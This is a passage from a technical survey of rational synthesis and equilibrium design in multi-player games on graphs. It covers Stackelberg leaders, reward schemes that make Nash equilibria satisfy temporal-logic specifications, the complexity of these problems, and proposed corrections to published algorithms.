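The followers are in equilibrium when none of them has a profitable deviation, which adds another quantifier to the non-cooperative condition. The full condition is that there is a σ₀ such that, for every choice of σ₁, …, σₖ, either the run satisfies φ or some follower has a profitable deviation. A single run can prove that the cooperative version has a solution, but a proof for the non-cooperative version has to cover everything the followers might do.

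In the three-state game, suppose the leader announces that it will wait in state 2 forever. The follower can then never reach state 3, so it loses nothing by staying in state 1, and the leader may fail. If the leader instead announces that it will move on to state 3, the follower's only good replies lead through state 2, and both players achieve their goals. The run that stays in state 1 is an equilibrium run only under the first announcement, even though the leader never moves on that run. An algorithm therefore can't list the equilibrium runs before choosing the leader's strategy.

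Condurache and colleagues use this game to show that a simpler method fails. In that method, the leader plays against a coalition of all the followers and wins if the run either satisfies φ or violates the conditions from the second step of the cooperative algorithm. The coalition wins the three-state game by staying in state 1, since that run never enters the follower's winning set, so the method wrongly reports that no solution exists. The error comes from counting runs that are equilibrium runs under some other strategy of the leader. Condurache and colleagues instead represent each strategy of the leader as an infinite tree, with a branch for every way the followers might play, and construct an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that solve the problem.

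*The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) handles simultaneous moves by replacing the automaton with a two-player game adapted from the suspect game. In each round, Eve chooses the leader's action and Adam the followers' actions. Eve then proposes deviations for followers who could do better, and Adam decides how play continues. Eve wins if the run satisfies the leader's goal or if a deviation she proposed shows that the followers were not in equilibrium.

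The three-state game also shows a weakness of yes-or-no goals. A follower who cannot achieve its goal has no reason to prefer one strategy over another, so a leader who needs its help must leave it something to gain. Kupferman and colleagues also study finer-grained goals, where a player has several LTL formulas and receives an integer reward that depends on which of them are satisfied.

### Complexity for yes-or-no goals

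The table gives results for turn-based games. EXPTIME, which lies between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME, allows running time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the size of the input. A parity goal assigns a number to each state, and the player wins if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. Programs often translate LTL goals into parity goals before solving a game.

| Players' goals | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of followers |
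|---|---|---|---|
| Reach or avoid certain states | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Visit certain states infinitely often | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Parity | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The bounds in the first two rows also hold for concurrent games. The last column matters in practice, because a system often has only a few components with separate owners.

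In 2016, Kupferman and colleagues stated a double-exponential bound for non-cooperative synthesis with LTL goals, using Strategy Logic, an extension of LTL that can quantify over strategies. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024) report in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* that this approach takes triple-exponential time, but that tree automata achieve the double-exponential bound. Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, tightened the upper bounds that earlier work had left open.

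### One follower with a mean payoff

Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2020), in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games*, study turn-based games between a leader and a follower with mean payoffs. Economists call a game in which one player, the leader, commits first a Stackelberg game. The adversarial Stackelberg value is the largest payoff the leader can secure when the follower may choose any best response, including the one worst for the leader. The cooperative Stackelberg value assumes that the follower chooses the best response that suits the leader.

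Suppose the leader runs a printing press and the follower is a customer. At the start, the customer either signs up or goes elsewhere. Going elsewhere pays the customer 1 per step and the leader nothing. If the customer signs up, the leader spends each step printing either for itself, which earns it 2, or for the customer, who then earns 2. If the leader promises the customer exactly half the steps, the customer earns 1 per step on average either way. A cooperative customer signs up and the leader also averages 1, but an adversarial one goes elsewhere and the leader earns nothing. If the leader promises 51 steps in every 100, the customer averages 1.02 by signing up, so even an adversarial customer does, and the leader averages 0.98.

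The leader can get as close to 1 as it likes, so the adversarial value is 1, but no strategy achieves it. Filiot and colleagues prove that some strategy always achieves the cooperative value, whereas the adversarial value may not be achievable. Coming closer to the adversarial value can also take more memory. A machine with m states repeats a cycle of at most m steps, so if it gives the customer more than half of those steps, the customer's share is at least 1/2 + 1/(2m). A leader may have good reason to offer more than the minimum, since its estimate of the customer's payoff may be slightly wrong. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-Payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines this problem.

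To prove that the adversarial value exceeds some number c, Filiot and colleagues look for a run on which the leader earns more than c. If the follower earns d on that run, the run must never pass through a state from which the follower could secure at least d while holding the leader to at most c. With c = 0.9, the promise of 51 steps in 100 gives such a run, because a customer who goes elsewhere earns only 1, less than the 1.02 on the run. The even split does not, because the customer can go elsewhere at the start, still earn 1, and leave the leader with nothing. This test shows that deciding whether the value exceeds c is in NP.

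These results are for a leader whose own goal is a mean payoff. They do not directly cover a designer with a temporal-logic specification.

The follower may also have no best response. In Brice's example, the follower can wait in state a for any number of steps before moving to state b. The leader announces that if the follower waits k steps, the leader will then repeat k steps in b followed by one in c forever. If the follower receives 1 for each step in b and 0 elsewhere, it averages k/(k + 1). Waiting longer always raises this average, but waiting forever yields 0. Since there is no equilibrium, the non-cooperative condition holds trivially. A leader can therefore pass the test by making stable behaviour impossible, which Brice calls the temptation of chaos. Filiot and colleagues avoid the problem by considering all responses within a small ε of the best. The leader in Brice's example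 needs unlimited memory to remember k. A single follower always has a best response to a finite-state leader, but several followers who move simultaneously may still have no equilibrium, so the designer should check that one exists.

### Several followers

Brice lists as an open problem whether any algorithm can decide the non-cooperative version for several followers with mean payoffs, even if the leader must use a finite-state machine. It appears to be still open as of December 2026.

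A designer can nevertheless search for a solution with a program that tries all the one-state machines for the leader, then all the two-state machines, and so on. The program builds each machine into the arena, which leaves an ordinary game among the followers. It then uses A-Nash to check whether all the equilibria of that game satisfy the specification. The program will eventually find a suitable machine if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and the designer will never learn that there is none.

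A similar gap exists for players who want to reach a target at the lowest cost. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) shows that the cooperative version is NP-complete when costs cannot be negative. The non-cooperative version is also NP-complete for a single follower, which corrects the harder bound in the paper's conference version. With two or more followers it is EXPTIME-hard, and nobody knows whether it is decidable. If costs can be negative, it is undecidable.

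Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, found an even sharper divide between cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis. They describe each player's preferences with an automaton that reads two runs side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. Such an automaton can rank several goals by importance or express cyclic preferences. With these preferences, cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete, but non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable, even for one leader and one follower. Checking a given finite-state strategy for the leader is PSPACE-complete in both versions, so the undecidability comes from searching for a strategy. This result does not answer Brice's question, because these automata cannot compare mean payoffs.

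### Followers who make only credible threats

A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the players never reach. This rules out threats that the players would not want to carry out. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a leader's strategy that works against all Nash responses also works against all subgame-perfect ones. However, a strategy that works against all subgame-perfect responses may still fail against a Nash response that is not subgame-perfect.

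For parity goals, *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* gives a method that takes double-exponential time, or single-exponential time if the number of followers is fixed. It takes polynomial time if, in addition, the followers only want to reach certain states. The method is a three-player game. The first prover plays the leader's strategy, and a challenger answers with a response by the followers that is meant to violate the specification. A second prover then tries to show that this response is not subgame perfect or that it satisfies the specification. The first prover must not see the exchange between the other two, because it might then adapt the leader's strategy to the objection, which a real leader cannot do after announcing its strategy.

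Followers may also act together. Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2021), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis*, treat them as a single player with several yes-or-no goals. This player accepts any result in which it could not meet another goal without giving up one it already meets. Deciding whether the leader can succeed against every such response is complete for NEXPTIME, the version of EXPTIME in which the algorithm may guess. *Memory requirements in non zero sum games* (2026) covers followers who remain separate but may deviate in groups. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, and the players may need exponential memory, whereas polynomial memory is enough if followers deviate only one at a time.

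### When a designer can use commitment

The designer must control a component, or spend resources to take control of one, and that component must be able to affect whether the followers achieve their goals. Robot A can time its own crossings, but it cannot affect robot B's deliveries. In the cooperative version, the designer must also be able to tell the followers which equilibrium to play.

The followers must know the leader's whole strategy, including its reactions to moves that nobody makes, because they can't learn those reactions by watching the game. If operator B always carries, it will only ever see A carry, whether A does so conditionally or unconditionally. B would do better to refuse if A carried unconditionally, so A has to publish its rule.

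B must also believe that A will keep to the rule. While B carries, A earns 2 per step but could earn 7 by refusing. If A's operator can secretly replace its program, it has an incentive to do so, and if B expects this, B will refuse from the start.

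## Paying players so that at least one equilibrium meets the specification

A designer who controls none of the components, or whose announcements nobody believes, can still change what the players earn. Equilibrium design does this by adding payments to the players' weights without changing the arena. In a weak implementation, the payments only have to ensure that at least one Nash equilibrium satisfies the specification.

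### Reward schemes and their cost

A reward scheme κ assigns a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 to each player i and each state s. The player receives this amount on top of its own weight whenever the game is in that state, so its new weight is

w′ᵢ(s) = wᵢ(s) + κᵢ(s).

Gutierrez and colleagues used the name "subsidy scheme" in 2019. The cost of a scheme is the sum of all its entries,

cost(κ) = Σᵢ Σₛ κᵢ(s),

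and a scheme is admissible if its cost is at most the designer's budget β. The weak implementation problem is to decide, for a given game, specification φ and budget β, whether some admissible scheme produces a game in which at least one equilibrium run satisfies φ.

The cost counts each reward once, however often the designer pays it. A reward of 1 in a state where the game stays forever costs 1, although the player collects it at every step. A reward of 10 in a state that the run visits only once costs 10 and has no effect on the mean payoff. The payout per step is the long-run average of the rewards along the run. It never exceeds the cost, but a designer with limited cash would have to calculate it separately.

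For example, suppose the designer wants the two robots to keep the middle column clear from some point on. They can do this by moving up and down their own sides of the grid, but each then averages −1, although it could secure 1/2. This run alternates between two states, one with both robots in the lower row and one with both in the upper row. If the designer pays each robot 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, each averages −1 + 3/2 = 1/2. A robot that leaves its side cannot do better, because the other can move into the middle column and stay there, which prevents the two paid states from recurring.

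This scheme costs 6, and the designer pays out 3 units per step forever. No cheaper scheme works. Because the robots may not stand still, no state can take up more than half of the steps, so a robot that needs an extra 3/2 per step needs rewards that add up to at least 3. The cost would be higher if the designer paid robot A for shuttling regardless of where robot B is, because a state records the positions of both robots and the designer would have to enter the same reward once for every position of robot B.

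With m pairs of player and state, the number of admissible schemes is

(β + m)! / (β! · m!).

Gutierrez and colleagues print an equivalent but longer expression. The formula counts the ways to distribute β coins over m + 1 boxes, one for each pair and one for the money that the designer keeps. Heads or tails has two players and three states, so m = 6. A budget of 1 allows 7 schemes, a budget of 10 allows 8,008, and a budget of 100 allows about 1.7 billion. For a fixed game, the number of schemes is a polynomial in β of degree m, so trying every scheme is impractical for all but the smallest games and budgets.

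### A repair for heads or tails

The game of heads or tails ends in state A or state B and has no equilibrium, so a budget of 0 is not enough for any specification. The table shows what each of the seven schemes with a budget of 1 achieves.

| Who receives the reward of 1 | Payoffs in A | Payoffs in B | Equilibrium runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none |
| Either player, in the starting state | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none |
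| Player 1, in A | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | none |
| Player 2, in B | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | none |
| Player 1, in B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | those that end in B |
| Player 2, in A | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | those that end in A |

A designer who wants the game to end in B has to pay player 1, who would otherwise lose there. Player 1 then receives 1 per step in either state and gains nothing by showing the other side of its coin. But it also has no reason to prefer B, so a cautious designer might pay it 2.

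### Rewards that help and rewards that harm

A reward can also raise a player's punishment value but never lower it, because rewards are never negative. The designer therefore has to raise the players' payoffs on the desired run without raising what they could get by deviating.

In the earlier example of two network operators, A has congested lines. If both carry each other's traffic, each earns 2. If only B carries, A earns 7 and B earns nothing. The punishment values are 5 for A and 1 for B, and in every equilibrium both operators end up refusing forever. The designer wants both to carry at the same step again and again.

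A reward of 1 for A in the state where both have just carried is enough. Suppose both carry at every other step and only B carries in between. A then averages (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and B averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so neither can gain by deviating. With a reward of 2, both can carry at two steps out of three, and with a reward of 3, they can carry at every step. The reward needed therefore depends on how often the specification requires both to carry. If both must carry at every step from some point on, the reward must be at least 3, since A would otherwise average less than the 5 it can secure.

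Paying A in the state where both refuse would make matters worse. B punishes A by refusing, so a reward of 1 in that state raises A's punishment value from 5 to 6.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm of Gutierrez and colleagues extends the check for E-Nash, mainly by adding the guessed scheme in the first line and the entire second line.

1. Guess an admissible reward scheme κ. For each player i, guess a punishing strategy for the others, which consists of one fixed joint action in each state. Also guess one state for each player.
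2. Add the rewards to the weights.
3. Compute a threshold zᵢ for each player i. Once the others' actions are fixed, player i alone chooses the path through the graph, and the most it can get from a state is the highest average on any cycle it can reach. The threshold is this value at the state guessed for player i.
4. Prune the graph by deleting the insecure joint moves, which some player i could turn into a move to a state with a value above zᵢ.
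5. Search the remaining graph for a run from the starting state that satisfies φ and pays every player i at least zᵢ. If there is one, answer "yes".

The answer is "no" only if no guess leads to a run. The second line must come before the third because the rewards can change the punishment values.

In heads or tails, suppose the algorithm guesses a reward of 1 for player 1 in B and guesses the starting state for both players. Player 1 now has a value of 1 in every state. Player 2 has a value of 0 in A and 1 in the other two states. Both thresholds are therefore 1, and neither player can reach a higher value, so the fourth line deletes nothing. The run that ends in B gives both players a payoff of 1, and the answer is "yes" if the specification is GF B.

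The published fourth line also deletes states, and in both the 2019 and 2024 versions it contains the reversed inequality already mentioned. A program that followed it literally would return "no" on every input, because the moves that survive the pruning lead only to states whose values are at or below the thresholds, and the printed rule deletes all of those states. The theorem behind the algorithm states the inequality correctly, so the error does not affect the results.

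### The linear program for GR(1) specifications

If the specification is a GR(1) formula, the fifth line can use linear programs like those for E-Nash. Write ψ for a left-hand condition of the formula, θ for a right-hand condition, and xₑ for the number of times that the run's repeating cycle uses edge e of the pruned graph. The main program has five constraints:

1. xₑ ≥ 0 for every edge e.
2. Σₑ xₑ ≥ 1. This excludes the solution in which every variable is 0.
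3. Σₑ xₑ · (w′ᵢ(e) − zᵢ) ≥ 0 for every player i, where w′ᵢ(e) is the player's weight, including any reward, in the state that e leaves.
4. For every right-hand condition θ, the variables of the edges that lead into states satisfying θ add up to at least 1.
5. For every state, the variables of the incoming edges and those of the outgoing edges have the same sum.

Each left-hand condition ψ has a further program, in which the fourth constraint instead requires the variables of the edges into states satisfying ψ to add up to 0. A formula with k left-hand conditions thus requires k + 1 programs, and the answer is "yes" if any of them has a solution. The solution may contain fractions, but multiplying it by a common denominator gives whole numbers that satisfy the same constraints.

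In heads or tails with thresholds of 1, the game never returns to the starting state, so the fifth constraint sets the variables of the opening moves to 0. The remaining variables are x, for waiting in A, and y, for waiting in B. Without a reward, the third constraint is −y ≥ 0 for player 1 and −x ≥ 0 for player 2, so both variables must be 0, which violates the second constraint. With a reward of 1 for player 1 in B, the constraint on y disappears, and x = 0, y = 1 is a solution.

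The third constraint is linear only because the algorithm has already guessed the rewards. If the rewards were variables too, the constraint would multiply them by the edge counts.

### Making sure that the solution is a single cycle

The chosen edges may not form one connected cycle, which can make the program answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

Suppose two workers each decide whether to join a project. If either stays out, both earn 1 per step forever. If both join, a manager sends them to site L, which pays the first worker 2 per step and the second 0, or to site R, which pays the first 0 and the second 2. They can never change sites, but the manager may close the site at any time, after which nobody earns anything. The manager earns 0 at every step. The specification requires the workers to be at an open site infinitely often.

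No equilibrium satisfies this specification, because at either site one of the workers earns nothing and could have earned 1 by staying out. Both workers have a threshold of 1, and the pruning leaves both sites in the graph, since the manager can hold a worker to 0 by closing the site. The linear program accepts a solution that waits once in L and once in R, which gives each worker an average of 1, but no run can visit both sites. A designer who relied on this answer would wrongly conclude that the project needs no payment, when it needs a reward of 1, for instance for the second worker at site L.

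Solving the constraints separately in each part of the graph whose states can all reach one another avoids this error, because L and R are separate parts and neither has a solution. Within a single part, however, a solution may still consist of several disconnected cycles. Ummels and Wojtczak join these into a run that needs unlimited memory, so finite-state machines require a stricter procedure:

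1. Take one reachable part of the graph. For a program that must avoid ψ, first delete the states that satisfy ψ.
2. Find every edge that appears in some solution of the first, third and fifth constraints. The sum of two solutions is again a solution, so a single solution uses all these edges.
3. If there are no such edges, reject the part. If they form one connected piece, accept it if it meets all the right-hand conditions that the program requires, and otherwise reject it.
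4. If they form several pieces, repeat the second and third steps within each piece.

Any suitable cycle is a solution, so it uses only edges found in the second step, and since it is connected, it lies within one piece. The procedure therefore never misses a suitable cycle. When it accepts a piece, the piece is connected and the walk can leave each state as often as it enters, so by a theorem of Euler a single closed walk uses each edge exactly as often as the solution prescribes. Each repetition works with fewer edges, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time, and repairing the linear programs this way does not make the problem harder.

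### How hard weak implementation is

Weak implementation is PSPACE-complete for LTL specifications and NP-complete for GR(1) specifications, the same as E-Nash for players with mean payoffs. Finding the payments does not raise the complexity because the algorithm already guesses punishing strategies and can guess the payment scheme too. A scheme is m numbers, none larger than β, so it is short to write down even though there are very many possible schemes.

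For LTL, searching for a run that satisfies φ and meets the payoff conditions takes polynomial memory, as it does for E-Nash. The full algorithm also guesses, but by Savitch's theorem the guessing can be eliminated while keeping memory polynomial, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard because it includes ordinary model checking as a special case. In a game with one player, weights of 0 everywhere and a budget of 0, every run is an equilibrium run, so the problem is to decide whether some run satisfies φ.

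The conditions on payoffs have to concern the long-run average of the whole run. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) showed in *Temporal specifications with accumulative values* that model checking becomes undecidable if LTL formulas may also contain conditions on the values accumulated so far, which here would be the players' running totals.

For GR(1), the problem is in NP because the guessed scheme and punishing strategies are short and a program can check them in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even with a budget of 0 and a specification that is always true, because it is then just deciding whether the game has an equilibrium. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this NP-hard by extending the walker's game, in which the walker can receive 1 per step in an equilibrium only if some assignment makes a logical formula true.

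The construction adds a new starting state, where the walker chooses between the original game and a second game that has no equilibrium and gives the walker 1 per step whatever happens. Heads or tails between two other players would serve as the second game. No equilibrium can lead into the second game. An equilibrium that leads into the original game must give the walker 1 per step, since the walker would otherwise choose the second. The combined game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula can be made true.

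### What unlimited money achieves

A simple scheme shows what a designer with unlimited money can achieve. Let Mᵢ be the highest weight that player i has in any state, and pay the player the difference everywhere else:

κᵢ(s) = Mᵢ − wᵢ(s).

Player i now earns Mᵢ at every step, whatever anyone does. Nobody can gain by deviating, so every strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium. If some run of the arena satisfies the LTL formula φ, then so does some run that ends in a repeating cycle, and finite-state machines can produce that run. So with enough money, weak implementation fails only if no run satisfies φ.

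Levelling the weights in this way is usually wasteful. In heads or tails, each player's highest weight is 1. Player 1 needs a reward of 1 in both the starting state and B, and player 2 needs the same in both the starting state and A. Levelling therefore costs 4, whereas the cheapest repair costs 1. The rewards in the starting state are wasted because the game passes through it only once. In the congested network, levelling costs 14 for A and 6 for B, although a single unit can produce an equilibrium in which both carry again and again.

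Levelling leaves the players with no reason to prefer one run over another, so all the runs that violate the specification become equilibrium runs too. The designer then depends entirely on the players being willing to follow its suggestion.

### How this differs from mechanism design

In mechanism design, the designer builds the game, as when a seller chooses the rules of an auction, including who wins and what the winner pays. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that this makes mechanism design closer to rational synthesis, whereas equilibrium design starts from an existing game and keeps its states and moves. The designer's goal in mechanism design also concerns the players' payoffs, while in equilibrium design it is a temporal property of the run, such as a clear middle column, which the players ignore when they choose their strategies.

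Economists often require a mechanism to be incentive compatible, meaning that players do best by revealing their true preferences. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Equilibrium design does not require this. The designer may also reward some players and not others, as in heads or tails, where only player 1 is paid to accept state B.

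Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole game, including every player's weights, so it doesn't need truthful reports. If the designer is wrong about the game, the repair may fail. Suppose player 1 actually values state A at 2 per step instead of 1. With a reward of 1 in B, player 1 is still better off in A and player 2 is still better off in B, so the game still has no equilibrium.

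## Paying players so that every equilibrium meets the specification

A designer who cannot tell the players which equilibrium to play needs a reward scheme that also removes the bad equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues call an admissible scheme κ a strong implementation of the specification φ if the game with the rewards added meets two conditions:

1. It has at least one Nash equilibrium.
2. Every Nash equilibrium run satisfies φ.

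The first condition excludes unstable games, such as heads or tails without payments, which would otherwise pass whatever the specification. With the reward of 1 for player 1 in B, heads or tails meets both conditions for the specification GF B. Strong implementation costs no more than weak implementation here, but in other games it costs more, and in some no payment can achieve it.

### The robots' game repaired

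In the robots' game, the bad equilibria are those in which both robots keep crossing the same square at the same time. Gutierrez and colleagues remove them by paying robot A one extra unit whenever it completes a delivery by arriving from (1,0), and robot B the same for arriving from (1,1). Each robot can earn this payment at either of its two corners.

A two-move crossing through the rewarded square now earns −1 + 3 = 2, an average of 1 per step. A two-move crossing through the other square still averages 1/2, and a crossing of three or more moves averages at most 1/3. Each robot can therefore guarantee itself an average of 1, whatever the other does, but only by eventually making every crossing in two moves through its rewarded square. In every equilibrium, robot A eventually crosses only through (1,0) and robot B only through (1,1), so from some point on they never meet.

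The scheme works by raising each robot's punishment value from 1/2 to 1. A higher punishment value is a hindrance in weak implementation, but it helps here because any run on which the robots keep meeting gives at least one of them a payoff below 1. The designer has to pay both robots, because if only robot A received the extra units, robot B would still have no reason to avoid (1,0).

### Payments against threats

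The robots cannot affect each other's payoffs, so neither can threaten the other. Where players can make threats, rewarding good behaviour at every step may not be enough. In the network example without congestion, suppose the specification requires both operators to carry traffic at the same step again and again. Weak implementation costs nothing because it is already an equilibrium for both to carry forever, but it is also an equilibrium for both to refuse forever. The table gives the payoffs per step, with A's first, without payments and under two reward schemes.

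| | No payments | 2 for each operator that carries | A scheme that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Only A carries | 0, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Only B carries | 3, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Both refuse | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Punishment values | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |

With a reward of 2 for carrying, each operator earns 1 more at any step by carrying than by refusing, whatever its partner does. Yet the run on which only A ever carries is an equilibrium run. B averages 3 on it and could earn 4 once by carrying, but A can threaten to refuse from then on, which would leave B with at most 2 per step.

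The scheme in the last column costs 7. It pays A 2 for carrying alone, and B 2 when both carry and 3 when both refuse. B can now secure 4, which it earns only at steps where both operators make the same choice. A can secure 2, and in a repeating cycle of such steps it earns that much only if both carry at every step. Every equilibrium therefore ends with both carrying forever. Paying B for mutual refusal removes A's threat, because B no longer loses anything when A refuses.

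### Two checks and a gap in the printed algorithm

The algorithm published by Gutierrez and colleagues guesses and prunes as it does for weak implementation. It then answers "yes" if some run in the pruned graph gives every player at least the guessed threshold and no such run violates φ. One such run is enough to show that an equilibrium exists, but the algorithm can miss an equilibrium that violates φ, because that equilibrium may need different thresholds, which the algorithm does not check.

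For example, suppose two firms each choose once between an old and a new technical standard. If both choose the new one, each earns 2 per step forever; otherwise each earns 1. The final state records both choices, and the designer wants both firms to adopt the new standard. Both keeping the old one is a bad equilibrium, because neither firm gains by switching alone. But if the algorithm guesses zero payments and a threshold of 2 for each firm, only the good run meets the thresholds, so the algorithm returns "yes" for a budget of 0. It would find the bad equilibrium only with a threshold of 1 for each firm.

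The designer needs a budget of 1, to reward the first firm in the state where it alone has adopted the new standard. The first firm would then give up the old standard even if the second kept it, and the second would follow. Both firms adopt the new standard in the only remaining equilibrium, so the game never enters the rewarded state and the designer never pays. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) therefore describes this kind of budget as a total commitment, unlike its own budget, which limits the rewards at each step.

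Guessing the punishing strategies causes another error, because a poor guess makes a punishment value look too high. This is harmless when searching for a good equilibrium, but it can make the algorithm miss a bad one. In the operators' game without payments, suppose the algorithm guesses that each operator punishes the other by carrying immediately after both have carried and refusing otherwise. Against this strategy, an operator can average 2 once both have carried, although its true punishment value is 1. With both thresholds at 2, the algorithm finds only the run on which both always carry and misses the equilibrium in which both always refuse.

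A correct procedure needs exact punishment values and has to try all the thresholds:

1. Guess an admissible scheme and add its rewards to the weights.
2. Compute every player's exact punishment value in every state.
3. Check that, for at least one choice of thresholds, the pruned graph contains a run that pays every player at least the threshold.
4. Check that, for every choice of thresholds, no such run violates φ.

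Once the scheme is fixed, the third step is E-Nash for a formula that is always true, and the fourth is A-Nash for φ.

Gutierrez and colleagues infer that their algorithm is correct from the theorem that characterizes equilibrium runs. By that theorem, a run is an equilibrium run if suitable thresholds exist, so ruling out a bad equilibrium means ruling out every choice of thresholds. They state this correctly for GR(1) in the main text of their 2019 paper, requiring that no vector of punishment values admit a violating run. The appendix and the 2024 version omit the word "no", which reverses the condition.

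For LTL specifications, strong implementation is still PSPACE-complete after the correction, like weak implementation. It is in PSPACE because a program can try the thresholds one after another and reuse the same memory. Both problems are PSPACE-hard because they include model checking.

### Finding a violation of a GR(1) specification

A run violates a GR(1) formula if all the left-hand conditions recur forever and at least one right-hand condition eventually stops recurring. The fourth step can therefore use one linear program for each right-hand condition θ. Each program keeps the basic constraints from weak implementation on edges, flow and payoffs, and adds two requirements:

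- For every left-hand condition ψ, the variables of the edges into states satisfying ψ add up to at least 1.
- The variables of the edges into states satisfying θ add up to 0.

A violating equilibrium exists if, for some thresholds, one of these programs has a solution that forms a single cycle. The procedure for connecting cycles in weak implementation also works here once the states that satisfy θ are deleted.

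Gutierrez and colleagues instead give a single program, which requires that "there exists" a right-hand condition whose edges add up to 0. This constraint is not linear, because solutions of homogeneous linear constraints can always be added, whereas the sum of a solution that avoids one condition and a solution that avoids another may avoid neither. The designer therefore has to try the conditions separately.

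The printed test also treats the left-hand conditions incorrectly. It searches separately for a cycle that avoids a left-hand condition and a cycle that avoids a right-hand condition, and reports a violation if it finds both. For example, a server that receives a request at every step and never replies violates the formula GF request → GF reply, but no cycle avoids requests, so the test finds no violation. A server that never receives a request and never replies satisfies the formula, but its only cycle avoids both requests and replies, so the test reports a violation.

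### Why GR(1) specifications become harder

For GR(1) specifications, a short proof can show that a weak implementation exists. For strong implementation, the proof would also have to rule out every bad equilibrium. An algorithm can guess the scheme and then use an NP oracle to check whether the new game has an equilibrium and whether it has a bad one. Strong implementation is therefore in Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

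Gutierrez and colleagues state that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. To prove hardness, they use a logical formula F that is a disjunction of short conjunctions over two groups of variables, x and y. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether some x-values make F true for all y-values. In the reduction, the designer sets the x-values through the payments, and any equilibrium that violates the specification corresponds to y-values that make F false.

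But their printed game has only two players, and such a reduction cannot work unless NP equals Σ₂ᴾ. For a fixed number of players, there are only polynomially many choices of thresholds. An algorithm can guess the scheme and optimal strategies that prove the punishment values, then try all the thresholds in polynomial time, so strong implementation with a GR(1) specification is in NP. The printed game also has states where a payment lowers a player's weight, which the definition of a reward scheme does not allow.

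The idea does work with more players. Three voters first choose a branch of the game by majority, and if all three disagree, the game goes to a safe state. When they vote unanimously, none of them can change the branch alone, so no payment can discourage them from choosing it. The branches are as follows:

- One leads to the safe state, where the game stays forever. This guarantees an equilibrium.
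- For each x-variable, one branch loops through two states, one for the variable and one for its negation. Each of these states has its own player, who may leave for an exit and stay there forever. These players have weights of 0 everywhere, so looping forever is an equilibrium unless the designer pays one of the two at their exit.
- The last branch is the walker's game from the proof that E-Nash is NP-hard, played on the negation of F. Whenever the walker picks an x-variable or its negation, the corresponding player from the loops may leave for the same exit.

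The specification, GF stopped, requires the game to reach the safe state, an exit or the end of the walker's game. The budget is one unit for each x-variable.

Stopping all the loops takes one unit per loop, so the designer must pay exactly one of the two players for each variable, which uses the whole budget. The walker can no longer use a literal whose player has been promised a reward, because that player would leave. The remaining literals define the x-values. The walker can then continue forever in an equilibrium exactly when some y-values make F false. So a strong implementation exists exactly when some x-values make F true for all y-values, which proves that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard when the number of players can grow.

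### Two rooms and unlimited money

With enough money, weak implementation succeeds whenever some run satisfies the specification, but strong implementation can fail even then. Suppose a single player moves between two rooms, left and right, and may stay or change rooms at every step. Both rooms have weight 0, and the specification is GF left ∧ GF right. Every run is an equilibrium run, including one that alternates between the rooms, so weak implementation costs nothing.

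Let a and b be the rewards for the left and right rooms. If a = b, the player still earns the same on every run, so staying in one room forever remains an equilibrium. If a > b, the player does best by staying in the left room. A repeating cycle that includes both rooms averages less than a, so the equilibria that met the specification disappear too. If b > a, the same holds for the right room. Some equilibrium therefore violates the specification under every reward scheme, whatever the budget.

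A cycle through both rooms earns a weighted average of a and b, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Najib and Perelli call state-based schemes "memoryless" because the reward depends on where the player is, not on how it got there. A payment that also depended on the previous room could reward the player for moving.

Even unlimited payments can also fail if the states don't distinguish enough outcomes. In the firms' game, suppose one state covers every outcome in which at least one firm keeps the old standard. If both firms keep it, neither can change the next state alone, so no payment attached to states can give either a reason to switch. A designer who finds that no scheme works should therefore check whether the model has merged outcomes that need different payments.

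### Specifications that forbid even one mistake

A safety specification says that something bad must never happen, as in G ¬crash. Mean payoffs are poorly suited to enforcing it because a single violation may not affect the long-run average. In the two-room game, suppose the player starts on the left and must never enter the right room. A reward of 1 on the left makes it best to spend almost all the time there, but a run that visits the right room once and then stays on the left forever still averages 1, so it remains an equilibrium however large the reward is.

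If the player could not return from the right room, a reward of 1 on the left would be enough, since entering the right room would reduce the average to 0. Safety specifications can therefore sometimes be strongly implemented. Strong implementation fails when players can violate the specification and then continue in a way that is as good for them as obeying it.

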